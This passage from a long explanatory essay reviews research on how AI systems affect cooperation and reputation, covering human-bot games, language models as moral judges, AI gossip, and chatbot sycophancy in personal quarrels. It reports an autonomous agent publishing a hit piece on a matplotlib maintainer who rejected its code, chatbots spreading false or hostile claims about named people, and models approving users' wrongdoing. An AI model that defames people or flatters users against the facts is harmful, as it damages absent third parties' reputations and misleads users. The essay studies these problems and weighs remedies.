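People also seemed to use different strategies with the AI than with a human partner. With a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat (40%), which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Nobody appeared to use it with the AI. There, 40% appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human. These estimates are uncertain because the AI rarely defected first, and someone who plays tit-for-tat with a partner that never defects looks exactly like an unconditional cooperator. If the difference is real, it did no harm with this AI but would leave people exposed to one that took advantage of them.

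### Why the results might differ

One likely reason is who receives the money. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), people repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for themselves. They made the less selfish choice 30% of the time with a human partner and about 24% of the time with a machine whose earnings went to a person. This fell to 14% when they had no information about the machine's earnings, and to 9% when they knew nobody would receive the earnings. Of the 160 earlier experiments reviewed in the paper, 132 gave participants no information about the machine's earnings.

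Harrell and Traeger didn't give it either, so some of their participants may have thought that tokens sent to a bot would be wasted. This would also fit the fairly modest penalty in the games where ChatGPT decided for a person, since that person kept the earnings.

The share of the benefit that goes to machines may also matter. In the ring, a gift to a bot benefited only the bot. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, people received two-thirds of the benefit that a contribution brought to other players, even when the fourth member was openly an AI. A reluctance to benefit machines would therefore have a much smaller effect there, perhaps too small to detect with 236 people.

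The experiments also differ in that some varied only the partner's label, while others compared real AI systems with real people. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games. People may have cooperated with it because it was a better partner than most people, even if they were somewhat reluctant to cooperate with a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that separated the effects of behaviour and label by giving people true or false information about whether their partner was a bot. Bots elicited more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. When people cooperate equally with bots and humans, the bots' good behaviour may therefore have made up for an unpopular label.

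This explanation fits the fair agents less well. In a second version of that experiment, students knew only that their partner might be a person or a machine. With no label to discourage cooperation, students should have cooperated more with fair agents than with people, but the main results stayed the same.

The experiments also gave people different reasons to cooperate. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while defecting on a cooperator earned 37. If a partner responded to defection by never cooperating again, the defector would gain 7 points once and lose 13 in every later round. Cooperating with such a partner therefore earns more on average if the chance of another round is above 35%, and here it was 80%. Even a selfish person had good reason to cooperate with a machine that would retaliate. In the ring, generosity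 towards a bot could benefit a person only by improving someone else's opinion of them.

The experiments that found no gap give good reason to doubt that people always cooperate less with machines. They don't contradict the finding that people get slightly less credit for helping a bot than for helping a person, because none of them asked people to judge somebody for how they had treated a bot.

### Bots that are more generous than people

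Bots can also distort reputations by behaving better than people do. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied 675 people in a trust game. A selector could send a question to each of two candidates and then entrust 10 points to one of them, which tripled the points. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots had no instructions about strategy, but they returned about 19 points on average, compared with about 11 for the human candidates.

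In the first experiment, nobody told the selectors about the bots. They could have noticed that the bots' replies were about two and a half times as long as people's, but they chose people and bots about equally often. By the last round, they expected people to return 13.7 points, but people typically returned 9.7, less than the 10 points the selectors had handed over. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors gave people credit for the bots' generosity. The human candidates were no more generous than those in all-human groups, so they hadn't followed the bots' example.

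The second experiment compared groups with and without labels. Selectors who could see which candidates were bots avoided them at first, but they learned from the results and, over ten rounds, came to choose bots more often than humans. Disclosure therefore made reputations more accurate, although selectors still underestimated the bots. It also meant that human candidates lost partners to bots. Unlike members of the ring, these selectors earned more by choosing a bot and saw the returns after every round, which may explain why their reluctance faded.

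### Cooperation with the next person

People may also carry habits they form with a bot into their dealings with other people, which is the idea behind norm leakage. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two further experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program that the researchers described as either a bot or a person. The program always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or chose at random. Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner, who was a real person.

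People whose first partner had always defected began the second game much like those whose partner had chosen at random, but became less cooperative after a few rounds. A partner that played tit-for-tat made people more cooperative with the next person, although in the second experiment this wore off about halfway through. These effects were about as strong when people believed the first partner was a bot as when they believed it was a person.

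Believing that the first partner was a bot also reduced cooperation with the next person, whatever the bot had done. For someone who would otherwise have cooperated half the time, the estimates imply a fall to about 32% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. The second estimate is more reliable. In the first experiment, people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was one too, which could explain some of the drop. The researchers had also paired people who had been through the same first game, so two discouraged players could reduce each other's cooperation further. In the second experiment, they paired people at random, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. Participants in the second experiment felt less empathy towards a bot than towards a supposed person, which statistically accounted for part of the drop in cooperation with the next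 person.

Mutzner and colleagues found no such carry-over when their participants played a single prisoner's dilemma after the group game. But each of the 236 participants made only one choice, so the researchers could easily have missed a fall of seven points like the one in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment. Their participants had also played the group game mostly with people, since only one of the four members was an AI. Harrell and Traeger's sessions lasted only about 10 to 13 minutes, so nobody yet knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

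## Language models that judge conduct and spread claims about people

When Mara refuses to lend her ladder, somebody has to decide whether the refusal was mean or deserved, and somebody has to tell the neighbours. Language models can now do both. They give opinions about people's behaviour when users ask, and they make claims about people whom nobody in the conversation has met.

### How one disagreement spreads

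Under private assessment, where observers form their own opinions, anyone who punishes a wrongdoer risks looking like one to people who disagree about the first offence. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma. Suppose Ana refuses to help Carl because she thinks he is a cheat. Ben sees this, but he thinks well of Carl, so he judges Ana to be bad and refuses when she later needs a favour. Dina, who thinks well of Ana, sees Ben refuse and judges him to be bad, even though he and Ana each refused only someone they believed deserved it.

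The damage depends on the assessment rule. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about Carl will reach opposite verdicts on Ana whether she helps him or not. If they agree about Carl, they will also agree about Ana, unless one of them makes a mistake. Let d be the share of people about whom two observers disagree, and x the chance that exactly one of the two makes a mistake in a given case. Once everybody has acted again, the share becomes

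d(1 − x) + (1 − d)x.

If each observer makes a mistake 1% of the time, x is about 2%. Two observers who start in complete agreement will then disagree about 2% of people after one round, 17% after ten and 43% after fifty. The share approaches one half, at which point they agree no more often than they would by chance, and a good reputation gives no information about the person who has it.

Under image scoring, observers consider only whether someone helped, which stops disagreements from spreading. Ben and Dina can disagree about Carl and still agree that Ana refused him. But image scoring gives people a reason to help cheats. Standing falls in between, because observers who use it always approve of helping, so a disagreement about Carl affects Ana's reputation only if she refuses him.

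A shared judge would solve the problem differently. If everyone took their opinion of Carl from the same source, Ana and Ben could not disagree about him, but everyone would also share that source's mistakes. Suppose 100 neighbours judge Carl separately, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, one wrongly refuses to help him and the other 99 still help. If all 100 rely on a single judge that is wrong 1% of the time, the average number of wrong opinions is still one, but there is a 1% chance that they all refuse, leaving nobody with a different opinion who might point out the error.

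If the mistake was random, Carl can recover, because the judge will probably assess his next good deed correctly. If it had a lasting cause, such as his name, the judge may repeat it.

### Extracting a rule from a language model

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) investigated which assessment rules language models apply as judges. They generated 43,200 short descriptions by combining five templates with 16 names and various requests, such as money to buy food. In each description, one person either helps another or refuses. The text also states whether the model previously thought the person asking for help was good or bad. The model then judges the person who helped or refused in one word, "good" or "bad".

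The researchers put these descriptions to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Grok 2 and DeepSeek R1. Each description fits one of four situations, depending on whether the person helped and whether the recipient was in good repute. Pires and colleagues counted "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0 and averaged the answers for each situation. The four averages make up the model's assessment rule. These are the shares of "good" verdicts for five of the models:

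| Model | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | Almost everyone is good |

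Apart from Llama 2 7B, the models generally judged that helping people with a good reputation is good and refusing them is bad. They differed over people with a bad reputation. Most approved of helping them but varied in how often they excused a refusal, which puts these models somewhere between image scoring and standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B leaned towards shunning, a rule that approves only of helping people with a good reputation. Anyone asked for help by a person with a bad reputation is therefore judged bad under this rule, whether they help or refuse.

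In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards standing, so they took more account of who the recipient was. The Llama and Gemma families did not. All 21 models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of which rule a current model would apply, but better evidence that models from the same developer can apply quite different rules.

Some models often declined to answer, which might be the better response in a real community. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, replied that it had too little information to judge somebody, especially when the person had refused to help or the description left the costs vague. The researchers excluded such replies, so the rule they extracted for this model covers only the cases it judged.

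### How much cooperation the rules sustain

Pires and colleagues then used each extracted rule in an evolutionary model of 100 people who repeatedly meet in pairs. One person in each pair can give up some of their own payoff to help the other. People follow one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only those they consider good. Everyone else observes the encounter and marks the potential helper as good or bad, with probabilities taken from the language model. Occasionally, people copy the strategy of someone who is doing better, or switch at random. Intended help fails 1% of the time, and observers misremember 1% of their marks. The model outputs the long-run share of encounters in which one person helps the other.

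When help was worth five times its cost and assessment was public, stern judging sustained cooperation in about 96% of encounters, standing in 75%, image scoring in 51% and shunning in 24%. Most of the language models applied rules that sustained cooperation in between 50% and 75% of encounters, and Llama 3.3 70B's rule sustained the most. GPT-4o's rule resembled standing but sustained less cooperation than that resemblance would suggest, because it excused a fifth of refusals to help good people, which let defectors keep a good reputation. Llama 2 7B approved of nearly everyone, and its rule sustained no cooperation.

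The order reversed when assessments were private. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero, as the punishment dilemma would predict. Only rules close to image scoring still sustained moderate cooperation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule did about equally well in both settings. Newer models' shift towards standing would therefore help cooperation on a platform that publishes one rating for each person, but harm it among people who keep their opinions to themselves.

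Assessment can be private even when everyone consults the same language model, because users bring their own opinions of the recipient. If Ana refuses to help Carl, a model that applies stern judging will rate her refusal as good when Dina tells it that Carl is bad, but as bad when Ben tells it that Carl is good. To agree about Ana, Ben and Dina would need a common record of Carl as well as a common rule.

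The model assumes that everyone consults the same system about every encounter and fully adopts its verdict, so these percentages are not forecasts. People who only partly trusted the advice would be less affected by it, and people who used different systems would have one more source of disagreement.

### When the errors follow a pattern

The descriptions never stated anyone's gender or region, but nearly all the models judged people differently depending on the gender and region their names suggested. On average, the models were more likely to approve when a woman refused to help a man and less likely when a man refused to help a woman. Verdicts also varied by region, particularly when the two people's names suggested different regions. The largest regional differences were almost 10%.

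These effects are small for a single verdict, but a shared judge would apply the same prejudice to Carl each time, whereas a hundred neighbours with different prejudices may partly correct one another.

The situation affected the models' judgments more than the names did. When the description specified a concrete request and its cost, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person than when it mentioned only unspecified help. Some of this difference is sensible, since refusing someone money for food is more serious than declining a vague request. But it also means that whoever describes an incident can influence the model's verdict by choosing which details to include.

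A wrong mark can do more damage when people cooperate in groups rather than in pairs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, modelled people who decide whether to contribute to a common pool after seeing the reputations of everyone else in the group. Under all of the 128 most successful rules for groups of three, people contribute if both of the others have good reputations, and a person with a good reputation withholds their contribution if exactly one of the others has a bad one. So if a judge wrongly marks Carl as bad, two group members with good reputations will withhold contributions that would have benefited all three.

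Twelve of these rules also have a tipping point. If too many people lose their good reputation, nearly everyone ends up with a bad one and cooperation stays low. Wei and colleagues found that giving language models more social information made them favour withholding help as a punishment, but the models did not fully follow the successful rules.

### Telling a model how to judge

Pires and colleagues tested four instructions that developers might use to try to improve a model's rule, and reported the results for four models. Each instruction was a single sentence added to the descriptions.

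Telling the models that the goal was to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring. Without this instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved of 62% of decisions to help a bad person and 70% of decisions to refuse to help one. With it, the figures were 87% and 44%. In the evolutionary model, image scoring does best when assessment is private but sustains less cooperation than standing when assessment is public. The instruction could therefore reduce cooperation in the public case.

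Another instruction asked the models to consider whether their opinion clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection. All four became less willing to approve of refusing to cooperate with a bad person, even though such refusals punish defectors under the standing and stern judging norms.

The other two instructions had less predictable effects. Asking Phi-4 to imagine being in the helper's position raised its approval of refusing a bad person from 53% to 84%. The same request made Llama 3.1 8B harsher, even towards people who had helped someone good. Asking Llama 3.1 8B what would happen if everybody judged as it did lowered its approval of helping a good person from 85% to 2%. The models are old and some are small, but developers probably still need to test how an instruction changes a model's verdicts, because its wording may suggest the opposite effect.

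### Artificial agents with a shared memory

An artificial agent could also influence reputations by taking part in a community. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled 100 people under private assessment who sometimes deal with an artificial agent instead of each other. The agent helps people it rates as good and refuses the rest. It may be one system or many copies with the same records, so the copies always agree about a person, even when the records are wrong. Pires and Santos assume that people judge the agent only by whether it helped, citing evidence that people judge machines by their actions and humans by their intentions.

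Without the agent, people hardly cooperated under any of the four rules except image scoring, even when recipients gained far more from help than helpers gave up. Under image scoring and standing, occasional contact with the agent was enough to raise cooperation. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation rose only with more frequent contact, but then it jumped sharply and nearly everyone cooperated.

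The agent makes cooperation advantageous by directing its help towards cooperators. It learns about people from how they treat it, so its records distinguish defectors from cooperators better than the neighbours' confused opinions do. It can also reduce that confusion, because if nearly everyone thinks well of the agent, they will agree that someone who refuses to help it has behaved badly. This effect depends on people judging the agent by a simple rule. When the modelled population applied stern judging to the agent as well, cooperation could still spread, but people disagreed about each other as much as before.

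Under shunning, disagreement about reputations rose along with cooperation after the agent arrived. People had agreed before then because nearly everyone thought badly of nearly everyone else.

In the populations that cooperated, most people ended up helping everyone and left it to the agent to refuse defectors. This saves them from keeping track of reputations, but a defector could exploit them if the agent broke down or somebody tampered with its records.

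In an earlier model with public reputations, the agents' effect on cooperation depended heavily on their strategy. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, found that when recipients gained twice what helpers gave up, adding four agents that helped only people in good repute to a population of 100 was enough to turn widespread refusal into widespread cooperation under three of the four rules. Agents that always refused to help destroyed any existing cooperation. Agents that always helped made little difference to how people treated one another, because defectors exploited them.

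Neither model has been tested on people, who may respond less than the modelled people do. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, people earned slightly less credit for helping a bot than for helping a person, but in the models, people get full credit for helping an agent with a good reputation.

### Chatbots as gossips

A verdict affects a person's reputation only if it reaches others. In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) argue that chatbots can pass such verdicts on as gossip. They define gossip as a speaker telling a listener something about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge and usually suggests that the person has broken a norm. The speaker may not know or care whether it is true. This definition does not require the speaker to be conscious, and Krueger and Osler do not think that chatbots are.

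Their main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times. In early 2023, he published an unsettling conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which called itself Sydney and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Later, friends and readers sent Roose screenshots in which chatbots from other companies criticised him. Google's Gemini described his work as sensationalist. Meta's Llama 3 accused him of manipulating Sydney and finished with "I hate Kevin Roose". Longreads quotes Roose as explaining that these systems had learned to associate his name with the downfall of a prominent chatbot.

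Krueger and Osler consider gossip between bots more dangerous than gossip from a bot to a user. People who gossip want their listeners to like and believe them, which limits how far they can exaggerate. If someone tells an absurd story about a colleague, the listener may start to doubt everything else they say, or may know the colleague and object. When one bot's output becomes another's training data, neither check applies. The claim could grow more extreme as it spreads, and the person it describes might never hear about it.

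The argument is plausible, but the Roose case doesn't establish it. Krueger and Osler infer that the accusations spread from bot to bot because, as far as they know, no human commentator had made them. But several models that learned from the same articles about Sydney could have produced similar criticism independently.

Takács and colleagues note that listeners give more credit to a story when it comes from several independent sources. A reader who gets the same complaint about Roose from three chatbots may therefore believe it too readily if all three drew on the same few articles. A single false answer can also harm someone's reputation even if no other chatbot repeats it. Krueger and Osler mention an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery.

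Gossip between language-model agents can also support cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play games in which they could help partners who would have no chance to repay them. After each encounter, the recipient could tell the whole group how the other agent had behaved, in one of five tones. Across eight language models, gossip increased cooperation, and the agents learned to exclude persistent defectors. These effects persisted despite some silence or lying, because agents could compare several reports with their own experience.

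Zhu and colleagues also worked out when gossip can sustain cooperation among purely self-interested agents. In an endless game where agents value each round at γ times the one before, it can do so when γ is at least c/b. The condition for direct reciprocity has the same form, with the chance of meeting again in place of γ. Universal refusal is also a stable outcome, so gossip does not guarantee cooperation.

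In these games, the agents reported on partners they had just dealt with and would later need the group's help. The chatbots that criticised Roose had never dealt with him and had nothing to lose by being wrong. The checks that Krueger and Osler worry are missing may therefore depend less on whether the speaker is a bot than on whether it witnessed what it describes and faces consequences for mistakes.

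### The agent and the maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, whom it had dealt with directly. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes himself as a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python tool for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review changes that other people propose.

Shambaugh had found a small way to make the software faster. He wrote it up as a task for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. Willison (2026) recounts that an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a clearly AI-generated solution, which Shambaugh closed. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets language models act online with little supervision. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of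 prejudice.

Shambaugh gives two reasons for rejecting the code. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions, to limit the burden on volunteers, and the task was meant to help a newcomer learn. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's post and not to his own account or the full discussion. This is his impression of comments about himself, but it is what one would expect when people hear only one side of a story. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and quoted Shambaugh saying several things he had never written. It took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

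The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a later post in Shambaugh's series, includes the operator's statement. The operator described the project as a social experiment, denied having ordered or read the attack before it appeared, and said most of their messages to the agent were a few words long. In one, they told it to respond to comments without asking. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, but also not to be an "asshole".

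Nobody has verified this statement. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He supports the first possibility by pointing out that the agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have, and that it later published an apology. But he also notes that the operator could have intervened at any time and left the agent running for six days, which counts against that possibility.

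Shambaugh thinks the answer makes little difference to the victims, since the attack was easy to produce and hard to trace either way. The difficulty of tracing it is the more serious problem for reputation. In Odouard and Price's model, honest gossip survived only because others could punish an agent that lied. Readers could think less of MJ Rathbun, but an operator can abandon such an account and lose almost nothing, and nobody knew whose reputation should suffer instead. Ars Technica, by contrast, had a reputation to protect, and it withdrew its article.

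Matplotlib's rule gives the project some protection by requiring a person to take part in each contribution. A project could go further and admit newcomers only when an established contributor vouches for them, which would put a known person's reputation behind every new account. That would make it harder for an anonymous agent to get in, but it would also shut out beginners who don't yet know anyone, the people Shambaugh had set the task aside for.

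## Chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel

Pires and colleagues gave their models short, neutral descriptions of how one stranger had treated another, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel is usually one of the people in it. That person tells the story, reads the chatbot's judgment and decides whether to use the chatbot again. The other person has no say, even though the advice may determine whether they get an apology.

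### Why cooperation needs repair

Suppose Mara and her neighbour Jon help each other every week. Helping costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the other, so each gains 2 a week. Both play tit-for-tat, copying what the other did the week before. One week, Jon forgets to help. The next week, Mara refuses to help him, while Jon helps her because she helped him the week before. The week after that, Jon refuses and Mara helps. A single slip can keep them alternating like this indefinitely, each averaging 1 a week instead of 2.

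Jon can end the feud by accepting that he provoked Mara's refusal and helping her anyway. He then gets 2 that week instead of 3, but 2 instead of −1 the following week. Conceding leaves him better off on average if the chance of another week is above c/b, which is one in three with these numbers. This is the same condition that made reciprocity worthwhile. An apology can prevent the feud if it convinces Mara, before she refuses, that Jon simply forgot.

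One of them has to apologise first, though, and Jon is unlikely to do so if he thinks the quarrel is Mara's fault. An adviser who has heard only his side may tell him that it is. If Mara's adviser tells her that it is Jon's fault, each will wait for the other to apologise.

Advising someone to repair a relationship is not always right. If Jon takes help every week and never returns it, Mara should stop helping him. A useful adviser has to tell a slip from exploitation, which is hard to do from one person's account.

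### How often models approve

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reported that 11 language models approved of their users' actions 49% more often than people did. Four of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven, which anyone can download, came from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

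The researchers used three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies approved of the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. Another 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The remaining 6,560 prompts described harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models approved of it 47% of the time.

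The headline figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a gap in percentage points. That would put the models' approval rate for ordinary advice at about 87%, whereas a 48% relative increase would put it at about 58%.

The rates for general advice and harmful behaviour also leave out replies without a clear verdict. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the advice questions and 1,432 of the harmful statements. The 47% approval rate for harmful statements therefore means that the model explicitly approved about one in ten of all of them, which is still a lot for behaviour such as forging a signature. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so the omitted replies may also do harm.

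Other people may disagree with Reddit's readers about who was at fault. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people posts of this kind, and the participants thought the poster was in the wrong only 62% of the time. Some of the models' apparent favouritism may therefore be reasonable disagreement, although Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used paid online raters as the standard.

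### What approval does to someone in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four quarrels from Reddit. Reddit readers had blamed the poster in these quarrels, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns in a live chat with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

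Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how the average ratings of people who received approval differed from those of people who received disapproval:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
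| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants' sense of being in the right rose by 25% and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10%. The effects were smaller than in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people already had opinions about their own lives. Warm wording made no measurable difference to either rating. Approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect.

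These ratings measure intentions, and people don't always do what they intend. The closest thing to a measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. In it, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The difference is large, but it doesn't show how many real quarrels ended differently.

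A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap could arise because approval made people stubborn, because criticism made them humble, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots with 1,099 people, though with different measures. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of the neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect in the Science experiments came from the critical chatbot encouraging repair. If so, switching from flattery to neutrality might achieve less than the table implies.

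Friends also take sides. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, approval affected participants' judgment of the quarrel about as much when they were told that a person had written the reply as when they thought an AI had. One-sided advice is therefore a danger whoever gives it, and AI adds to the danger mainly by making such advice more common and available at any hour. The evidence that it is more common comes from a comparison with replies from strangers online, and Jon's best friend might approve of him more often than they do. But the friend may also know Mara, hear her version later and have to get along with both of them.

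### Approval as a training signal

Participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. Across the experiments, they rated the quality of approving replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the approving adviser about 6% to 9% more in the imagined quarrels with varied wording and in the live chat. They were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

People also preferred a sycophantic chatbot when they could compare it with alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

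Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If Jon gives a high rating to a reply that blames Mara, training on that rating makes similar replies more likely. The reply harms Mara as well as Jon, but she can't rate it because she never sees it. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their experiments show that the incentive exists, but they did not train any models to test how strongly it affects them.

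Warning users does not seem to solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less, but the warning did not measurably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The experiment could not entirely rule out a small benefit.

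### Newer models and better tests

Developers can also train against sycophancy. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to find conversations in which people sought personal guidance, from a sample of about 639,000 conversations with its Claude models in March and April 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding that 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophancy, rising to 25% for those about relationships. After Anthropic added training data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, but the improvement shows that a developer need not simply follow users' preferences.

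Results also depend on where researchers test a model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave the same prompts to four models through their consumer apps and through the interfaces that software developers use. They scored replies for siding with users, validating them, softening criticism and accepting their version of events. Averaged over these measures, sycophancy was more common in the apps for three of the four:

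| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Most studies use the developer interface, so they may underestimate what ordinary users encounter. Klem and Peters could not determine which features of the apps were responsible.

But these averages partly measure tact. Isley and colleagues used a language model to rewrite critical comments from Reddit so that they acknowledged the poster's point of view. The rewritten comments kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher for sycophancy on measures similar to those in the table. Someone can tell Jon that forgetting is easy to do and that he still owes Mara an apology without flattering him.

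A better test of how a model affects repair is whether it clears both parties to the same quarrel. Klem and Peters tested this with 1,000 pairs of stories, each pair telling one quarrel from both sides. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. A model that tells each of them they did nothing wrong gives neither a reason to apologise. DeepSeek did this in 43.0% of pairs in its app and 82.3% through the developer interface, while ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in its app than through the developer interface. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so clearing both sides was also the only way to answer that nobody was to blame.

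Isley and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict changed when they retold the user's story in the third person, and their results were more reassuring. Their score is 0.5 if the model treats the two versions alike on average, and higher if it tends to be more lenient towards someone speaking for themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. The older, downloadable Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

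These results can be consistent with those of Klem and Peters, even setting aside the difference in models. Retelling Jon's story in the third person removes the clue that Jon is asking but doesn't add anything he left out. Telling the story from Mara's side changes which facts come first and how they sound. A model with no bias towards its user could still reach the wrong verdict because it has only the user's account.

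### Bringing in the absent person

One remedy is to train a model to consider the people its user is talking about. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, PlurPO, in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. Their example is an academic who asks whether it's all right to have AI write their reviews of other people's papers.

The model first lists people the advice could affect and keeps the three most relevant. In this case, they are the papers' authors, the organiser who oversees the reviews, and the user's partner. It then drafts ten replies, some from those people's points of view. A fixed copy of the model judges whether each person, including the user, could accept each reply. The researchers then train the model to prefer replies that everyone could accept over replies that at least one person would veto.

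The researchers tried the method on downloadable models from four developers. They report that without it, a model cleared 75.0% of the users whom Reddit readers had blamed, and with it, 34.1%. The model cleared both sides of the same quarrel 62.9% of the time without the method and 26.6% with it. However, the method also made the model more likely to blame users whom readers had cleared, which could lead someone to apologise to a person who is exploiting them. The simulated bystanders are also based only on what the user has said. If Jon doesn't mention that Mara was ill that week, the model's version of Mara can't bring it up.

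Training a model to stay neutral worked less well. When a user admitted to having cheated on his girlfriend, a model trained for neutrality told him that his feelings were valid and did not mention the cheating. The PlurPO model called the cheating a betrayal of trust. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested only the models' replies, so it is unknown whether people who receive such advice apologise more or switch to another chatbot.

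The answer may depend on how the chatbot delivers criticism. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, participants rated tactful versions of critical human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Models' own comments were already fairly tactful, and rewriting them raised ratings by only 0.13 points.

Telling a model to be more tactful made its verdicts more lenient towards the user. Claude Sonnet 5's score, for example, rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Having the model decide first and then rephrase its answer avoided most of this increase, with a score of 0.48. A chatbot could therefore coach someone kindly through an apology, as long as it decides who was at fault before choosing its words.

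### From one quarrel to everyday habits

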